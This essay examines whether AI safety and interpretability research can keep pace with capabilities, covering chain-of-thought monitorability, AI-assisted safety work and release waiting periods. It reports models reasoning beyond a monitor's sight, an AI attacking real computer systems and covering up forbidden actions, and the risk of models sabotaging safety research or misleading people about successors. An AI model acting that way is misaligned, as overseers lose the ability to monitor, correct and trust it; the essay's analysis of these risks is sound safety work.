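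OpenAI's findings support the same conclusion. In December 2025, Guan, Wang and colleagues found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that most leading models were fairly easy to monitor, but warned that this might not last as models were scaled up further or trained differently. According to Lindsey, OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* found that models' ability to reason without writing their reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. If this link holds, the advances that make models more capable are also making them harder to study.

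Cammarata's work suggests an opposite trend inside the network, where newer architectures seem to have made neurons easier to interpret. A model's neurons may therefore become easier to read while its written reasoning becomes less informative. For now, the loss of informative reasoning probably matters more, because a person can read a page of reasoning in a few minutes, whereas an explanation built from neurons takes many experiments and has to be checked by people.

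Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its plans partly for this reason. In the update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey writes that the team now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is developing ways to monitor a model's activations directly, to catch misconduct the model never puts into words. It also investigates incidents in which Claude did something unwanted, such as attacking real computer systems or trying to cover up forbidden actions. Those investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

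This is a sensible response to a growing lag, because the team is choosing questions it can answer while the answers still matter. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. But researchers who spend all their time on the current model may learn little that will help with the next one. Anthropic's team has kept some research that should stay useful for longer, including work on how training shapes a model's behavior. If researchers can predict from a training plan what kind of model it will produce, they can start work before the model exists.

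### Putting AI to work on safety first

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *AI for AI safety* (2025) that people should use AI labour to keep safety work ahead. The essay describes a capabilities feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up the development of still better AI, and a safety feedback loop, in which better AI that people can use safely helps them make AI safer. Carlsmith wants the safety loop to outpace the capabilities loop, or to restrain it. Chen and colleagues work on automated researchers for a similar reason. They say automation becomes more important for letting safety research keep pace as AI begins to build itself.

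In the model of the lag, safety teams that refuse to use AI fall behind faster when the rest of the company uses it. If agents help a company release AI models every 6 months but its safety researchers still work by hand, the lag grows by 18 months per generation instead of 12.

Carlsmith's case for acting early depends on a "sweet spot" of capability, in which AI systems can greatly strengthen people's defences but can't yet overpower them. People may be unable to use more capable systems safely. Any tests, monitors and explanations that researchers produce with these systems' help during the sweet spot will be ready when more dangerous systems arrive. AI could also assess risks or help governments verify an agreement to slow down.

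One objection is that people cannot check AI's research when it matters most, because the hardest questions about a highly capable model often have no known answers to check against and no safe way to test them. Carlsmith considers this objection and the possibility that models would sabotage safety research while cooperating on everything else. A system that can determine whether its successor is safe may also be able to mislead people about it.

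Carlsmith replies that much of the useful work does not require this kind of trust. People can test a new monitor by seeing whether it catches planted misconduct, and they can test an explanation of a behaviour by changing the network in a way that should stop the behaviour if the explanation is right. They can also use AI to improve their checking methods before relying on them. If they can't check AI's work on a problem, they can do that work themselves and accept that it will be slow.

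The reply is convincing for tests and tools, but the work that people still do themselves then limits the overall pace. Suppose a fifth of the 24 months is judgement that people won't hand over to agents. That part takes 4.8 months however many agents they have. Researchers could still keep up with a new generation every 6 months if agents did the rest quickly enough, but they could not keep up with one every 4 months.

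The other main objection, which Leike acknowledged in 2022, is that AI labour may speed up capabilities research more than safety research. Suppose AI cuts the time needed to explain a generation of models from 24 months to 6, but also cuts the time between generations from 12 months to 4. The lag still grows by 2 months with each generation. A safety team that builds better research agents could even fall further behind if the capabilities team at the same lab gets more out of them.

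AI companies are already building research agents for capabilities work, so safety teams that decline to use them would slow that work very little. Companies also partly decide how much safety and capabilities research each gain from the agents. A company can give its safety researchers a larger share of the agents and chips, and interpretability experiments often need fewer chips than training does. It can also favour safety projects that do little for capabilities, such as tests for deception.

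These replies justify using AI for safety research, but they don't show that it will be enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland of the AI Futures Project doubts that people are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with the companies' "nebulous plans" to use AI for the research. If research can't speed up enough, the remaining option is to slow the arrival of new models.

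### Slowing the models down

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei argues that companies should pace their progress so that work on the risks has time to keep up. Amodei dismisses 2023 proposals for a pause because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, and compares studying them to doing psychology experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and act on their own, so Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

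*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation, including a speed limit to stop AI from building its successors without human involvement. One way to impose such a limit is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could extend the wait.

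Anthropic is trying a shorter version on its own. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for capabilities research. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its weights from theft and improve its alignment.

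The waiting period is an unusually direct way to change the balance, because it doesn't apply to safety research. While it lasts, the company can use its best model for safety research but not for capabilities research, which is Carlsmith's proposal on a small scale. If new generations come every six months, a 14-day wait gives safety research this advantage about 8% of the time, and a 90-day wait about half the time. But the company has to decide which research counts as capabilities research, and Westover and Sheffield found no rule that exactly separates the two.

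Critics think 14 days is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that Anthropic is six generations away from a model it could no longer stop. Even if all progress halted during every wait, the total gain would be 84 days (6 × 14). Häggström also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do.

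Progress would not halt, since the company can go on using its older models and people. Lifland's forecasts take this into account, with wide uncertainty:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

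The forecast generously assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland estimates that the six-week delay to pretraining, with the rest of the company's research continuing, delays dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though the true figure may be slightly higher.

Amodei defends the six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because a six-week delay can take away much of Anthropic's lead over a competitor and hardly change when dangerous AI arrives.

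The value of a wait also depends on what researchers can do during it. If explaining a generation of models takes 8 months, 14 days is about 6% of that time. That is enough for automated audits and for several rounds of corrections like those in Chen and colleagues' experiment, where agents had 48 hours per failure, but not enough to discover why a model deceives people. Anthropic's commitment sets the length of the wait but doesn't require the safety work to reach a particular result, so an alarming audit finding on the thirteenth day would not, under that commitment alone, extend the wait.

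Developers could also make their models easier to study. AISI recommends that they protect the kinds of evidence that oversight now relies on, and invest in newer methods in case that evidence fails. For example, a company might reject a design that reasons without readable text, even if it performs slightly better. In the model of the lag, if explaining is three times as fast and releases come every six months, cutting the work needed to explain an AI model from 24 months to 18 would help as much as adding two months to the release cycle.

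Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then negotiate an international slowdown lasting many years. The United States' lead over China is too small for it to slow down for that long by itself. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

Part of their disagreement is about how much work is left. In the model above, one extra year at four times the old speed would be enough to explain two generations, which would make Amodei's year or two very valuable. If the hardest questions need ten years of work that AI can barely speed up, a year or two would not be nearly enough. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, because nobody has fully explained even one of the leading models. Companies could provide some evidence by publishing, at each release, which safety questions about the previous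 model they had answered by then and which answers still held for the new one.
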